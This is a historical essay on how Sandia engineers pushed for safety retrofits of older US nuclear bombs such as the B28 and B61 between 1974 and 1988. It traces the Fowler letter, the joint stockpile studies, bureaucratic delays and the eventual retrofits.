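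Fowler signed the letter, although Sparks, as president, could have signed for the whole laboratory. Stevens's explanation is that Sandia and Los Alamos had designed all the weapons on the list, that Fowler ran Sandia's part of that work, and that the Livermore branch was not directly involved. He then adds, "This was the official story," and offers no other. But Small Staff had rejected the retrofit in February, and a letter from one vice president committed Sandia's management to less than one from its president would have.

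### Cotter's reaction and Fowler's position

Don Cotter took the letter especially badly. He was a former Sandia engineer who had argued for flight-sensing switches in 1955, and he was now the assistant to the Secretary of Defense for atomic energy. He also chaired the Military Liaison Committee, as Walske had. Some people at the Pentagon called it the "Halloween letter" because it supposedly shocked Cotter so much. Schlosser quotes his response: "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe. Who do you guys think you are?"

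The distribution list, which includes nobody from the Defense Department, may explain some of this. Cotter probably learned secondhand that his old laboratory had put a warning about his department's weapons on file. Fowler had followed the proper route, since Sandia worked for the AEC and Graves was the official to approach, but Cotter could easily have thought Sandia had gone behind his back.

His question about authority was fair, but the department believed the weapons were safe largely because their designers had said so, and the designers had changed their minds. When Cotter and Graves later visited Sandia to see burned and crushed weapon parts, both reportedly became so angry that, in Stevens's words, "their comments defied reason."

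Cotter's office was more receptive to safety improvements for weapons that had not yet been built. Colonel Richard Brodie, the executive secretary of his committee, soon acted to make IHE mandatory for the B77. Like Graves's September letter, this improved a future bomb but did not change any already on alert.

Fowler, a vice president of a laboratory that depended on government work, took a risk by telling the government in writing that weapons in service were not safe enough. He kept his job, but Peurifoy later wrote that Sandia, the AEC and the Defense Department had all "abused" him for the letter, without saying how. In May 1975 the Military Liaison Committee approved a joint safety study of the entire stockpile. SAC's crews continued to stand alert with the weapons on Fowler's list while the study went on.

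## Safety studies and briefings, 1975–1981

According to Stevens, the joint study was the government's main response to the Fowler letter. Fowler had asked for action on the weapons carried by aircraft. Cotter's committee instead gave ERDA and the Defense Department a year to evaluate every nuclear weapon in the stockpile.

Stevens calls the official reaction to the letter "mostly delaying actions in the guise of requiring detailed safety studies," but he also thought the engineers who carried out this study did remarkably good work. Both judgments are plausible. Schlosser quotes the Defense Department's argument that "the magnitude of the safety problems is not readily apparent," which was true, since Fowler had not estimated the danger. But the department could have limited ground alert with these weapons to essential missions while it studied the problem, as Fowler had suggested, and no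 source reports that it did.

### The joint stockpile study

The committee copied the study's design from the successful special safety assessment that Walske had ordered in 1972 for Safeguard, the Army's planned defense against ballistic missiles. A steering group supervised that assessment, and a task group of engineers did the technical work. One of them, Jack Hickman of Stevens's department, discovered that a single fault could launch the Sprint, one of Safeguard's missiles. If a short circuit connected a large generator to the wrong wire, the current could burn through an open safety switch and fire the launch circuits. The engineers corrected the fault. They could not correct some other weaknesses in time, so a new safety rule kept crews from connecting the warhead until the missile was about to go into its silo. The Army accepted the rule, although it made the crews' work harder.

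Safeguard, however, was still about eighteen months from deployment, and the Army could not deploy a new system until the Secretary of Defense had approved its safety rules. The weapons in the 1975 study were already deployed and would stay on alert regardless of when or whether the engineers finished.

ERDA and each of the three services formed a technical working group. A steering group kept their methods consistent, settled disagreements and decided which weapons to review first. Stevens credits the services and laboratories with choosing members for their technical ability rather than their experience on the older safety committees, which judged weapons by qualitative standards.

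Spray and his colleague Jay Grear devised the method and persuaded the groups to use it. The services had not agreed on what counted as safe, and the Army's safety committee did not use Walske's numerical limits, so Spray and Grear gave everyone a single definition of the "modern safety standards" mentioned in the charter.

The groups then rated how safely they judged each weapon's hardware would respond in an accident. They also ranked the accidents on a severity-likelihood index. Stevens's example, for a missile's re-entry vehicle, includes an aircraft crash with fire, a burning pool of aircraft fuel, a lightning strike, an accidental launch and a collision with a fuel truck. The groups could use the ratings and the index together to set priorities. For example, a bomb with doubtful switches would need attention sooner if it was usually kept under a fueled aircraft than if it was kept in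 a storage bunker.

The method did not require anyone to calculate the probability that a bomb would detonate. Stevens had long distrusted such calculations. He had seen military contractors claim probabilities as low as one in a hundred billion, which no accident data could have supported, and in 1970 he and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore branch had agreed not to put numerical probabilities in their own safety analyses. The drawback was that the ratings still depended on judgment, so they could help an official decide which weapon to fix first but not how much to spend on it.

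Stevens writes that the working groups, like Sandia, found the older weapons' behavior in severe accidents "unpredictable". Engineers chosen by the services had therefore helped to confirm Fowler's warning to Graves, making it harder to dismiss as one laboratory's opinion.

The charter then required the services' own safety groups to review the engineers' findings. The civilian agency had one vote in these groups, and Sandia's adviser had none. Neither the engineers nor the safety groups could order a retrofit.

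ERDA acted much faster on a study of its own operations. Between 1973 and 1977, a group that included several Sandia engineers examined how the agency moved nuclear weapons by road, rail and air. They collected national accident rates and estimated how much heat and impact each weapon could take before its high explosive went off. They found that crashes during takeoff and landing were the main danger. ERDA stopped shipping weapons by air, improved the insulation of its rail cars and bought a fleet of specially protected trailers. Stevens, who conceived the method, explains that the group relied less on its estimate of the total risk than on how much each proposed measure would reduce it.

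This comparison weakens the argument that nothing could be done until the danger was better known. The transport group was also uncertain about its numbers, but ERDA ran the shipments and could change them without asking another agency. The bombs on alert belonged to the Air Force in practice, and taking them off alert would have affected war plans.

### Studies alongside the joint study

While the joint study was under way, the Joint Chiefs of Staff conducted their own review of current and future nuclear weapon systems. The review was supposed to cover safety, security, command and control, but its members concentrated on use control (measures to prevent unauthorized use, such as coded locks). They left accidental detonation to the joint study and, according to Stevens, did little significant work on plutonium contamination and largely ignored security.

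Bill Hoagland of Sandia was invited to work full time on the Joint Chiefs' review, but neither Sandia nor the civilian agency received the results. The review reasonably left accidental detonation to the engineers already studying it, but withholding the results did not make sense, because Sandia designed the locks and would have to build any improvements. A plan for modernizing old bombs also had to cover locks and safety switches together, since technicians would not want to open the same bomb twice.

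Another study examined what weapon designers called "popcorn", which the National Security Archive describes as the danger that one weapon's accidental detonation would set off others stored or carried nearby. Los Alamos had considered the problem in 1960. In June 1975 officials at Los Alamos and Livermore wrote that new analysis had shown "there may be a problem". They suggested including it in the joint study, but a separate group under the Defense Nuclear Agency did the work and reported in 1977. Like Fowler, these officials raised doubts in writing about weapons their own laboratories had designed, and Stevens regards their letter as a good example of whistleblowing.

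Together, these studies allowed officials to say for more than two years that they were examining the subject, without deciding what to do about any of the bombs on Fowler's list. None of the studies was obviously unreasonable. The joint study compared weapons, the popcorn study addressed a different physical danger, and the Joint Chiefs were entitled to review command and control.

### The 1977 stockpile initiative

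In the autumn of 1977, Richard Brodie, by then an assistant to Peurifoy at Sandia, tried to turn the joint study's findings into a schedule. He knew how the Pentagon planned the stockpile because, before retiring from the Air Force, he had been Cotter's executive secretary and had helped to make IHE mandatory for the B77.

Brodie's report, completed that November, proposed retiring, refitting or replacing weapons in order of priority. Schlosser writes that the B28 bomb came first and the W25 warhead of the Genie air-to-air rocket second. Brodie also calculated how much work the laboratories and factories could do each year and fitted the program within their planned capacity. Stevens calls this a "truly outstanding illustration of systems analysis". The report addressed Graves's point from three years earlier that safety changes had to be part of a larger plan for the stockpile.

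The plan was then under review for more than a year. The Department of Energy's Albuquerque office prepared its own version and sent it to headquarters in August 1978. The department forwarded the proposal to the Pentagon in September. By 20 March 1979 the Pentagon had replied, endorsing the goal of better safety and control "in principle". It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for further study of ten other weapon systems and recommended leaving out seventeen more. It preferred to replace old weapons with new ones and would allow retrofits only if they did not interfere with new production.

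The Pentagon had reasons to prefer replacement. A new bomb could have both ENDS and IHE, while a refitted one might have only ENDS. Retrofits also took up factory time and temporarily removed weapons from their units. But when the Pentagon stated this preference, SAC's most widely deployed bomb, the B28, had already lost its planned replacement. Fowler had expected the B77 to replace the B28s that SAC's aircraft carried internally, but the government canceled the B77 in December 1977 because it cost too much.

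The Pentagon's condition about new production also overrode Brodie's priorities. He had ranked the weapons by how urgently they needed attention, but even a bomb at the top of his list would have to wait if new weapons needed the same factory.

Turnover in both departments slowed the work further. In the fall of 1977 Cotter cut the Military Liaison Committee's staff to save money, reducing its nuclear safety officers from three to one. James Wade succeeded him in 1978. At the Energy Department, the office that coordinated the plan had at least three directors in a decade, and Stevens says Sandia provided the continuity. The Army proposed a different solution for one of its warheads and began a long internal review, but the proposal came to nothing.

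The program still lacked money in April 1980, when Sparks told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget did not include the funds requested for it. He said he hoped the fiscal year 1982 budget would include them. Stevens, who drafted the testimony, was frustrated by what he saw as a lack of national resolve. He also had Sparks raise the matter when signing Sandia's contribution to the annual report to the President on nuclear weapon safety.

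### The burned-board briefings

Sandia's engineers gave briefings as well as writing studies. In a secluded part of Sandia's Building 892, Spray showed visitors weapon parts that had been burned or crushed in Sandia's tests or in real accidents, and explained what had happened to them. The talks became known as the "burned-board briefings", after a charred circuit board from the W72 warhead.

The exhibit suited Stevens's view that engineers should argue about safety by putting the hardware on a table, saying how it would behave and inviting skeptics to prove them wrong. Even an officer who did not understand probability calculations could see that the burned board no longer matched its circuit diagram.

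Spray's boards proved that a fire or a heavy current could create new electrical paths, but not that those paths would often, or ever, set off a complete bomb. A nuclear detonation requires enough electrical power to reach particular parts of a weapon in a way that fires its detonators properly. A visitor could therefore accept everything Spray showed him and still think a detonation too unlikely to justify an expensive retrofit.

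In mid-1985 Stevens estimated that Sandia had given about 245 briefings to 2,200 people since January 1975. Only about 800 came from outside Sandia. They included several secretaries of the military departments, generals and admirals, chairmen of the Military Liaison Committee and members of Air Force scientific panels, along with many of their staff. By 1990 the total had reached about 5,000 people, but Stevens does not say how many of those added after 1985 came from outside Sandia.

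These totals can mislead about the effort to persuade Washington, because Sandia employees, about 1,400 of them, made up nearly two-thirds of the audience in the first ten years. A list in Peurifoy's papers of senior officials briefed at Sandia has many names for 1975, none for 1976, and one each for 1977 and 1978. The gap covers most of the period in which the joint study was finished and Brodie wrote his plan. The list does not suggest a steady campaign, though it would not include briefings held elsewhere.

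Briefing Sandia's own staff was worthwhile because designers who had seen the damaged parts were more likely to put strong and weak links in new weapons. Sandia controlled much of that design work, but it could not make the military retire existing weapons such as the B28. Until the late 1980s, briefings outside Sandia did little to change the weapons already on alert. A briefing for Senator John Glenn then helped bring the W69 to the attention of the Secretary of Energy.

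### The Air Force looks again

On 13 June 1980, Peurifoy, Burks and Spray briefed Major General Howard Leaf, the Air Force's Inspector General. As far as Stevens knew, Leaf's office had never before been involved in nuclear weapon safety, which the Air Force handled separately from flying safety and personnel safety. Leaf was not responsible for running SAC or buying weapons, so he had less reason than most generals to defend past decisions in those areas.

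Two accidents in September made the subject more urgent. A B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and a few days later a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its warhead out of the silo. Peurifoy went to Damascus as Sandia's representative. That summer Stevens had recommended sending a senior weapon designer to accidents instead of the staff member who advised the relevant safety group. In October, Burks cited the accidents when he explained Brodie's program to Wade and the Military Liaison Committee.

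The Energy Department also wanted to reassure the public. At its request, Orval Jones of Sandia assembled a package of briefing material, including answers to 117 possible questions and a 243-page summary of the safety features in each weapon. Livermore and Los Alamos preferred something much shorter and more general, and Stevens says the package got little use. Only the summary of safety features was kept up to date, because emergency response centers needed it.

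In December, Peurifoy took his case to Edward Giller, the retired Air Force general to whom Walske had addressed his safety standards in 1968. Giller relayed it to the Air Force chief of staff, Lew Allen, who had worked at Los Alamos early in his career. The following month Peurifoy briefed Leaf again, this time with the head of the Air Force's nuclear safety directorate.

Schlosser describes a 1980 Air Force study that rejected Sandia's claim that older weapons would behave unpredictably in an accident. Stevens reports that Leaf commissioned an opinion from Harold Smith, a consultant then working with the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board. The opinion concerned a B28 in a burning B-52. It may have been part of the same study, but neither account establishes this.

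Smith thought the weapon's behavior in a fire was highly predictable. He expected the fire to create so many short circuits to ground that power could not reach the critical parts, making the bomb a dud. He considered this a problem of reliability, not safety. Stevens calls the argument "incredibly naïve" because it resembled the assumption that Spray's tests had undermined. Spray had found short circuits between separate parts of a board, which could carry power to the wrong place as well as drain it away.

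Smith may still have been right about most fires. Nobody had shown that a burning B28 was likely to detonate. But the Walske standards allowed only a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear detonation per accident, so it was not enough for Smith to show that a dud was the usual result, and past accidents could not establish that the risk was low enough.

By Schlosser's count, 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire in accidents without a nuclear detonation. Suppose that each exposure carried the same probability of detonation, *p*, and that one result did not affect another. The largest value of *p* that would still leave a 5 percent chance of 23 exposures without a detonation satisfies

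(1 − *p*)²³ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 0.12.

The accident history included 23 exposures without a detonation, which ruled out only probabilities above about 12 percent per exposure at 95 percent confidence. The actual probability could have been far lower. But if it had been one in a hundred, ten thousand times the Walske limit, there would still have been about a 79 percent chance of seeing no detonation in 23 exposures. To support a limit of one in a million at the same confidence, the services would have needed about three million comparable exposures without a detonation.

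The real fires also involved different weapons and burned at different temperatures for different lengths of time. A bomb that survived a brief fire provided little evidence about a B28 trapped under a burning aircraft full of fuel. The calculation therefore probably makes the accident history look more informative than it was. It showed that Sandia's opponents could not use the lack of detonations to claim that the old weapons met the Walske standards, but it did not prove the opponents wrong.

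According to Schlosser, the Air Force study urged the service to speed up the proposed retrofit of the B28 and, until the bombs were modified, to take "extraordinary steps to prevent and ameliorate fires" that might involve them. Better fire protection made sense even for someone who disagreed with Spray about circuits, because it would also reduce the chance of scattering plutonium and did not depend on new parts from Sandia.

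Schlosser writes that the Air Force followed neither recommendation. Stevens, usually the harsher critic of the services, reports that Leaf's interest led to better firefighting at SAC bases and changes in how crews on alert started their B-52s' engines. These changes may have fallen short of what the study urged, which would explain why the two accounts differ. They made a fire less dangerous but left the bombs unmodified, and by Schlosser's account the B28 retrofit did not begin until 1984.

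## New weapons: where the engineers could refuse to sign

While the B28 still lacked new safety parts, Sandia was designing the same kind of parts into new weapons. According to Stevens, ENDS was the standard approach for new designs by about 1972. Peurifoy later wrote that he required it in all new designs after he took over weapon development in September 1973. Both accounts can be right if he made an existing practice mandatory.

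It was easier in practice to build ENDS into new weapons than to add it to existing ones. Every bomb needs a switch between the aircraft and the detonators, and in a new design a strong link could replace the older motor-driven switch. Nobody had to open a finished bomb or take it away from a unit on alert, and Sandia did not have to admit that an earlier design was inadequate. The Defense Department had also included Walske's limits in its written requirements for new weapons, so an engineer who left out ENDS would have needed another way to meet them.

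Inside Sandia, the safety specialists relied on persuasion. Stevens insisted that a weapon's project engineer and the managers up to Sandia's president were responsible for its safety. Spray's division could invent and promote safety features and give advice, but Stevens made no part of his department responsible for certifying other people's designs. Spray later said that he had no authority and did not want any, because designers listened more carefully to a colleague who was independent of their project. Designers did not welcome all of his suggestions, and he occasionally had to take a dispute to Howard. Only managers such as Peurifoy had the power to stop a weapon.

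### When the new weapons arrived

The first bombs designed with ENDS, a new version of the B61, probably entered the stockpile in 1977, not in 1976 as Peurifoy wrote. Stevens writes that the B61-5, the first weapon with most of the latest improvements in safety, security and control, reached production in late 1977. Sandia was disputing the proposed safety rules for that bomb in December 1977, which fits his date. No other version of the B61 fits Peurifoy's description, because Fowler had found that the B61-0, B61-1 and B61-2 all fell short, and the B61-3 and B61-4 came later.

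Peurifoy's second date is 1979, when versions of the B61 became the first bombs in the stockpile with both ENDS and IHE. These were presumably the B61-3 and B61-4, whose safety features Sandia and Los Alamos had been studying in early 1974. The date is plausible because Fowler said the original B61 also took about five years to develop.

Peurifoy dates the first missile warhead with both features to 1981 but does not name it. It was probably the W80, the warhead of the air-launched cruise missile. Two other candidates came too late. At the end of 1981, Livermore was still trying to change the safety parts of the W84, a warhead for a ground-launched cruise missile, and the Army had not finished its early safety studies of the Pershing II missile, which would carry the W85.

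If Stevens's dates are right, ENDS took about five years to go from standard practice to a production bomb, even without a fight over retrofits. Some of the delay in making the stockpile safer was therefore the time needed to develop a weapon. That development time does not explain why the older bombs stayed on alert unmodified for so much longer.

### The major assembly release

Before a new weapon could enter the stockpile, Sandia had to sign a major assembly release, which is, in general terms, the laboratory's statement that a finished weapon is fit to hand over to the Defense Department for specified uses. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy refused to sign the release for any new bomb or warhead that lacked the new safety devices, and that such a weapon could not enter the stockpile without his approval.

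The claim is credible because Peurifoy ran weapon development from 1973 to 1983 and Schlosser interviewed him at length. But the claim seems to rest largely on Peurifoy's recollection, and the public accounts do not name a weapon he held up or give a date for a refusal.

Peurifoy's rule seems to have had limits. The B61-2 was entering the stockpile without ENDS in 1974, when he already had the job, and nothing suggests that he withheld his signature to keep it out. He may have applied the rule only to later designs, or adopted it only after the Fowler letter failed to produce results.

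Peurifoy may never have needed to reject a finished weapon, because a project engineer who knew Peurifoy would not sign had little reason to spend five years on a design without a strong link. The lack of a recorded refusal is therefore weak evidence against Schlosser's account. But it also makes the effect of Peurifoy's signature hard to measure, because Walske's requirements and Spray's advice were also pushing designers toward safer designs.

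The engineers' threat to refuse to sign worked better for enhanced nuclear detonation safety than for insensitive high explosive. Sandia designed the switches and could insist on them, but Los Alamos or Livermore chose the high explosive. New warheads for submarine missiles continued to use conventional explosive in the 1970s and 1980s.

Peurifoy could use Spray's test results to stop a new bomb by withholding approval, but he could only use them to support a recommendation about weapons already on alert. Sandia had released those weapons years earlier and did not have to renew its approval after the tests.

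### Arguments among the designers

Although the services mostly accepted ENDS in new weapons, Livermore resisted Sandia's version of it. Livermore and Sandia's branch there first worked with ENDS in May 1974, on the B77, which was to be their first complete bomb project. By mid-1977 the B77's cost was causing widespread concern. Livermore blamed ENDS and claimed that Sandia's design was pricing new weapons "out of the market."

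The charge that ENDS had made the B77 too expensive to build was serious, because it meant that ENDS had helped keep SAC's older B28s in service. Stevens writes that later reviews attributed the cost to the many new technologies throughout the B77, and that ENDS had been "a convenient scapegoat." He was defending his own department's work, but the explanation is reasonable, since other new bombs with ENDS reached production.

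Livermore also began to design its own safety devices. The first idea used an electronic logic circuit, which reviewers considered weak because a single event could bypass it. The second was mechanical and began as little more than a lock on a wire that a motor would pull out. In 1977 and 1978 Livermore developed it into a device that needed a unique signal to operate, as a strong link does. The laboratory circulated reports on the work for review, and one reached a Sandia vice president in a blank envelope.

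In early 1979 Livermore announced that it intended to use its device in the W84. Sandia's top managers discussed the plan that July, and Cook told Livermore that the device would be a backup for one of the warhead's two strong links. Eight months later, Livermore made an improved version its first choice. By late 1981 its project leader was proposing to replace the other strong link as well.

Stevens recorded some of the arguments in a working paper. One was that Sandia's approach put "all the eggs in one basket." The objection had some merit, because if the same group designs both strong links, one misunderstanding could defeat both. Stevens's main worry was that the laboratories would divide responsibility for safety further, and he also saw a risk in bringing in designers and manufacturers who were new to safety devices. Both sides wanted devices that would keep the warhead from arming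 by accident, but they disagreed about who should design them.

The Army had a similar dispute with Sandia over the Pershing II. In 1975 an Army selection board chose Sandia's proposals for the equipment to arm and trigger the warhead, in both air-burst and ground-penetrating versions. The authority above the board gave the air-burst version to Picatinny Arsenal instead, on grounds of nuclear safety. Its commander was Samuel Skemp, by then a colonel, who had objected to Sandia's flight-sensing switches in the 1950s. Stevens, who was on the losing side, called the safety argument "flaky at best." Sandia's designers estimated that the decision added 15 to 20 pounds to the weapon and about $30 million to its lifetime cost.

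Picatinny's safety group later tried to rewrite the Army's design guidance for nuclear weapons. Stevens saw this as an attempt to make Picatinny's equipment the only recognized source of safety for the Pershing II and to ignore the ENDS features Sandia was putting in the W85. As he remembered it, he got one of Spray's engineers assigned to the work, and the resulting guidance was reasonably objective.

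### The Air Force's three conditions

Peurifoy's notes describe the Air Force as supporting new safety devices, provided that they did not require:

- modification of any aircraft then in operation;
- additional actions by the crew;
- Air Force money.

This is Peurifoy's summary, not an Air Force policy document, but it fits what happened. The civilian agency paid for a new bomb, and if its safety parts worked automatically, the crew had nothing extra to do. There were also sensible reasons for the conditions. Any change to an aircraft takes it out of service for a time, and a crew can get an extra cockpit step wrong in a hurried takeoff.

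The third condition resulted from how the government paid for weapons. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that follows the weapons laboratories, published a summary of e-mails that Peurifoy wrote in retirement. In one, he complained of the Defense Department's "free goods" attitude and said that it should pay for the production of nuclear weapons. He also wrote that he had "made a mistake" in 1975 and 1976, when he took part in a government study that recommended against moving the weapons program to the Defense Department.

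If the services had paid for production, they might have ordered fewer weapons, but those weapons would not necessarily have been safer. A service choosing between strong links and more bombs within the same budget might have chosen more bombs. The study's final report had relied heavily on the argument that safety needed the independent judgment of two departments, and giving one of them all the money could have weakened that independence.

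The first condition was the hardest for ENDS to meet, because the aircraft had to send the unique signal. Sandia had known this since its bomb studies of 1968 to 1970, which paired a switch operated by a train of electrical pulses with new aircraft equipment to produce them.

SAC accepted coded locks after refusing them for almost twenty years, which gave Peurifoy a way around the problem. The locks required new control boxes in the cockpits of SAC's bombers, which Sandia was to produce under a contract with the Energy Department. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy quietly had a unique signal generator put in each box, next to the coded switch that would open the locks. Schlosser calls this "a bit of devious behavior, on behalf of weapon safety."

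The arrangement seems to have met all three conditions. SAC was already going to install the boxes, so the generator required no separate change to the aircraft. The Energy Department's contract covered producing the boxes, and nothing suggests that the generator gave the crew another task. This also helps explain why the same service could oppose one safety device and accept another, since its objections were often to the work and expense of installation.

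How much Peurifoy concealed is less clear. Sandia had briefed the Defense Department on ENDS in 1970, and the Air Force knew that the new bombs needed a special signal, because its requirements for the B61-5 allowed for an aircraft that could not send one. SAC may not have known, or not have cared, what else was in the box. But quietly adding equipment to a bomber was risky for a laboratory that depended on the services' trust. If the generator had failed and left a bomb unable to arm, officers who remembered the Polaris warhead would have had good reason to be angry.

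### The B61-5 and the F-4

No such solution was available for the F-4, the aging fighter that could not send the B61-5 its arming signals after takeoff. The Air Force therefore required Sandia, in writing, to put a selector switch on the outside of the bomb. When set to override, the switch bypassed one of the bomb's two safing components, which removed much of the improvement that ENDS provided.

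Sandia had thus built and released a bomb whose safety device could be bypassed. The Air Force wrote the safety rules that determined how long each bomb would spend in override. The Joint Chiefs and the civilian agency had to review these rules, and the Secretary of Defense then had to approve them before the bomb could go into service on the F-4. The Defense Department and the civilian agency had disagreed since the 1950s about whether the agency had to formally consent or only had to be consulted. Either way, the Secretary could approve interim rules without the agency's consent if he judged that the military needed the weapon in place.

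The Air Force proposed that crews set the switch to override when they loaded the bomb and leave it there throughout quick reaction alert. This suited its need for speed, because nobody would have to touch the bomb after an alarm. But the safing component would be out of the circuit the whole time the aircraft stood alert, when a fault in the F-4 could send stray voltage into the bomb.

Sandia objected in a letter to the Energy Department on 23 December 1977, saying it saw no "clearly compelling operational need" to bypass the part that protected the bomb from stray voltage. There had been at least five stray-voltage incidents on F-4s in the previous four years, and in one of them the voltage had operated a bomb's safety component.

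The letter went to the department's Office of Military Application, the successor to the division Graves had run. The office, apparently offended, told Sandia to stop replying to it directly and to send comments to the department's Albuquerque office. The Albuquerque office would combine them with other comments, try to settle any disagreements and forward what it considered appropriate. Until then, Sandia's president could send the laboratory's views on safety rules straight to headquarters.

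Howard then learned that the department had already approved interim rules without consulting the people in the field, and protested in a strongly worded telex. His draft warned that safety rules might lack civilian signatures, "a situation I believe is unfortunate if not illegal." Stevens persuaded him to change "if not illegal" to "if not contrary to statutory intent."

Stevens also got the department to hold a field review, an older procedure in which Sandia had a vote instead of just an adviser. He had fought for years to keep this procedure in the regulations, although the department had almost stopped using it. He nominated his own director, Leon Smith, as Sandia's voting member. Smith had backed Peurifoy's idea for unique-signal switches in the 1960s. Stevens wanted someone who clearly spoke for top management and thought that a director counted as a company officer, but he later found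 out that only vice presidents and above did.

The reviewers met at a NATO air base in West Germany and recommended approving the Air Force's rules. Smith sent headquarters a separate technical opinion. He wrote that crews could meet the Air Force's own readiness timeline without bypassing the safing component at loading, and that it would be better to wait until the last opportunity before takeoff. His proposal required no changes to the F-4 or the bomb, but it added a step for ground crews when they had the least time.

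Only Sandia's side of this dispute is public, so the Air Force may have had better reasons than Stevens reports. On Stevens's evidence, Smith had the stronger argument, because he accepted the Air Force's deadline and still found no need to leave the bombs in override for the whole alert.

The episode came during a wider argument about whether the Energy Department had an equal say in the safety of weapons in military hands. In May 1978 Sandia received a Pentagon draft of an agreement between the two departments. Stevens writes that it would have made the Energy Department entirely subordinate on the subject. Sparks and Howard objected strongly, and the departments did not reach an agreement until 1983.

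Sandia could have taken the F-4 dispute to higher officials but chose not to. Stevens was certain that this was partly because the F-4 would soon lose its nuclear role.

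## Two retrofits: the B61-1 and the B28

The two retrofits that the Pentagon accepted in March 1979 were apparently for SAC's B28 bomb and for the B61 family, which included another SAC bomb, the B61-1. The B61-1 needed far more work, since each bomb had to go back to the factory, while technicians could modify a B28 in the field with a kit. Yet the B61-1 program went ahead with no recorded halt, and the B28 program ran out of money a year after it began.

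### Rebuilding the B61-1

The first B61s entered the stockpile in January 1968, two months before Walske set his limits. The military expected to keep them, and they were more than five years newer than the B28FI, the version of the B28 that bombers carried internally. In his 1977 plan, Brodie proposed rebuilding the B61-1 with ENDS, IHE, a better coded lock and a device to disable the bomb. He labeled the proposed version "B61-X, High Yield", so safety was not the only aim.

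Sandia National Laboratories' report on the rebuilt bomb also reprints an August 1978 paper in which the Energy Department's Albuquerque office wrote that engineers had already defined the changes in detail and could mostly use parts then in production. The obstacle was space at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembled nuclear weapons. The office suggested making the parts in advance and installing them whenever a delay to a new weapon freed time at the plant. This was a sensible way to carry out the retrofits under the Pentagon's rule that they must not interfere with new production.

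In its March 1979 reply, the Pentagon asked for more than the rebuild the Energy Department had proposed. It wanted every B61-1 rebuilt, starting in fiscal year 1983 to coincide with changes SAC had requested for its B-52 and FB-111 bombers. It also wanted extra hardware so the bomb would work on aircraft that could not send a unique signal. Officials were to check every year that the bomb and aircraft programs were still coordinated, and to continue the bomb program only if the aircraft program kept its funding.

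This arrangement gave SAC a reason to support the rebuild, because its modified bombers would need compatible bombs. It also meant that a cut in the aircraft budget could have ended an otherwise sound safety program.

The rebuilt bomb, the B61-7, had four main improvements:

- ENDS;
- IHE;
- a Category D permissive action link, which had a million possible codes and limited the number of attempts, whereas the older Category A and B locks had 10,000 codes and no such limit;
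- a command disable system, with which authorized personnel could make the bomb unusable.

The lock and the disabling system protected mainly against theft and unauthorized use. The work had to be done in a factory because replacing a bomb's high explosive with IHE means taking apart its nuclear components. IHE made the B61-7 a more complete safety improvement than the B28 kit, which left the conventional explosive in place.

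A panel from the Air Force, Army and Navy reviewed the B61-7 design in July 1985 and found that it met its requirements with two minor exceptions. One concerned the chance of a premature detonation after a crew had dropped the bomb and did not affect its safety on alert. The Pentagon accepted the B61-7 that November.

In March 1986 Major General George Withers, who ran the Energy Department's weapons office, wrote to thank Sandia for bringing the program in "on schedule". He addressed the letter to Tom Cook, by then Sandia's executive vice president, who had led the opposition to retrofits at the February 1974 meeting.

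Withers must have meant a revised schedule, because Brodie had put the rebuild in the program for fiscal year 1980 and the Pentagon had asked for it in 1983. SAC received its first B61-7 in 1985, eleven years after the Fowler letter, and the factory was due to finish the conversion in 1990.

Even so, the program did what Fowler had asked. According to *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy's annual report to the President for 1988, B61-7s had replaced all the B61-1s on alert aboard B-52 and B-1B bombers. The Pentagon had barred the remaining B61-1s from alert. Versions of the B61 for fighters were much further behind. The B61-0 and B61-2 had also been on Fowler's list, but the factory was not due to start converting them until 1991 and 1993.

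### The B28 kit

Brodie had put the B28FI first on his list, but he treated its retrofit as temporary. Under his plan, the Air Force would install kits in fiscal years 1979 and 1980, and the B77 would replace the bomb between 1982 and 1985. Peurifoy circulated the plan on 30 November 1977. The government canceled the B77 the following month, which left the B28FI with no replacement and no expected improvement except a kit meant to cover a few years.

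The Albuquerque office still called the kit an interim measure in 1978. According to the papers in Sandia National Laboratories' appendix, it conceded that the kit was not adequate in the long term for a bomb on alert. The office also argued that the Air Force might not need to modify every B28FI, since only the bombs on alert had both unreliable safety devices and high exposure to accidents.

The kit changed how the bomb got its high voltage. The existing design used an arm/safe switch on the high-voltage side and a high-voltage thermal battery, which stays inert until heat melts the salts inside it. Sandia would remove both, add a strong link, and use a low-voltage supply to feed a transverter, which raises the voltage. A fire could then no longer produce high voltage just by heating the battery.

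Sandia began developing the kit in April 1979, within weeks of the Pentagon's letter. A shortage of production money then delayed it by a year, which fits Sparks's complaint to Congress in April 1980. While Sandia was still designing the kit, the Air Force's own 1980 study recommended speeding up the retrofit, and a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons burned at Grand Forks.

In the late summer of 1981 Sandia's president, George Dacey, told the Energy Department that the design was complete. By then the retrofit also included a Category D lock and better protection against electromagnetic radiation. The factory in Kansas City expected to ship the first kits in April 1983. It would also check the firing sets from the old bombs, because engineers had begun to doubt the reliability of the capacitors in them.

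These additions made sense while technicians had the bomb open, but they also gave the program more parts to buy and test. The B28 kit, like the B61-7, offered the military more than safety, so a lack of other benefits cannot fully explain why it stalled.

Schlosser writes that the retrofit began in 1984 and stopped a year later because the program ran out of money. His starting date is compatible with Dacey's if the kits arrived late or the Air Force took some months to begin installing them.

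The difference between the two programs probably had more to do with the consequences of cutting their funding. SAC was changing its bombers to suit the B61-7 and expected to use it for many years. The B28 was due for retirement as soon as a replacement arrived, and until then SAC could keep it on alert unmodified. Officials looking for savings could therefore stop the B28 retrofit without losing any weapons.

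### What officials told the President in 1988

Schlosser's account of a halt in 1985 seems at odds with the report to the President for 1988, in which the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy said that the Air Force had finished retrofitting the B28s and B53s on alert.

Both accounts can be correct. A joint review in March 1988 recommended funding to continue the "ongoing" B28 retrofit, so work had evidently resumed by then. The departments also claimed completion only for the bombs on alert. The Pentagon had barred unmodified B28s from alert and from exercises in which crews loaded extra bombers as they would in a crisis. The public record does not show when funding resumed, and censors removed the number of B28s the Air Force modified.

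Completing the retrofit therefore depended partly on reducing the number of bombs that needed it. This improved safety and was close to what the Albuquerque office had suggested ten years earlier. But the ban on unmodified bombs needed no kits, and the Pentagon could have imposed it in 1974 if it had been willing to keep fewer B28s on alert.

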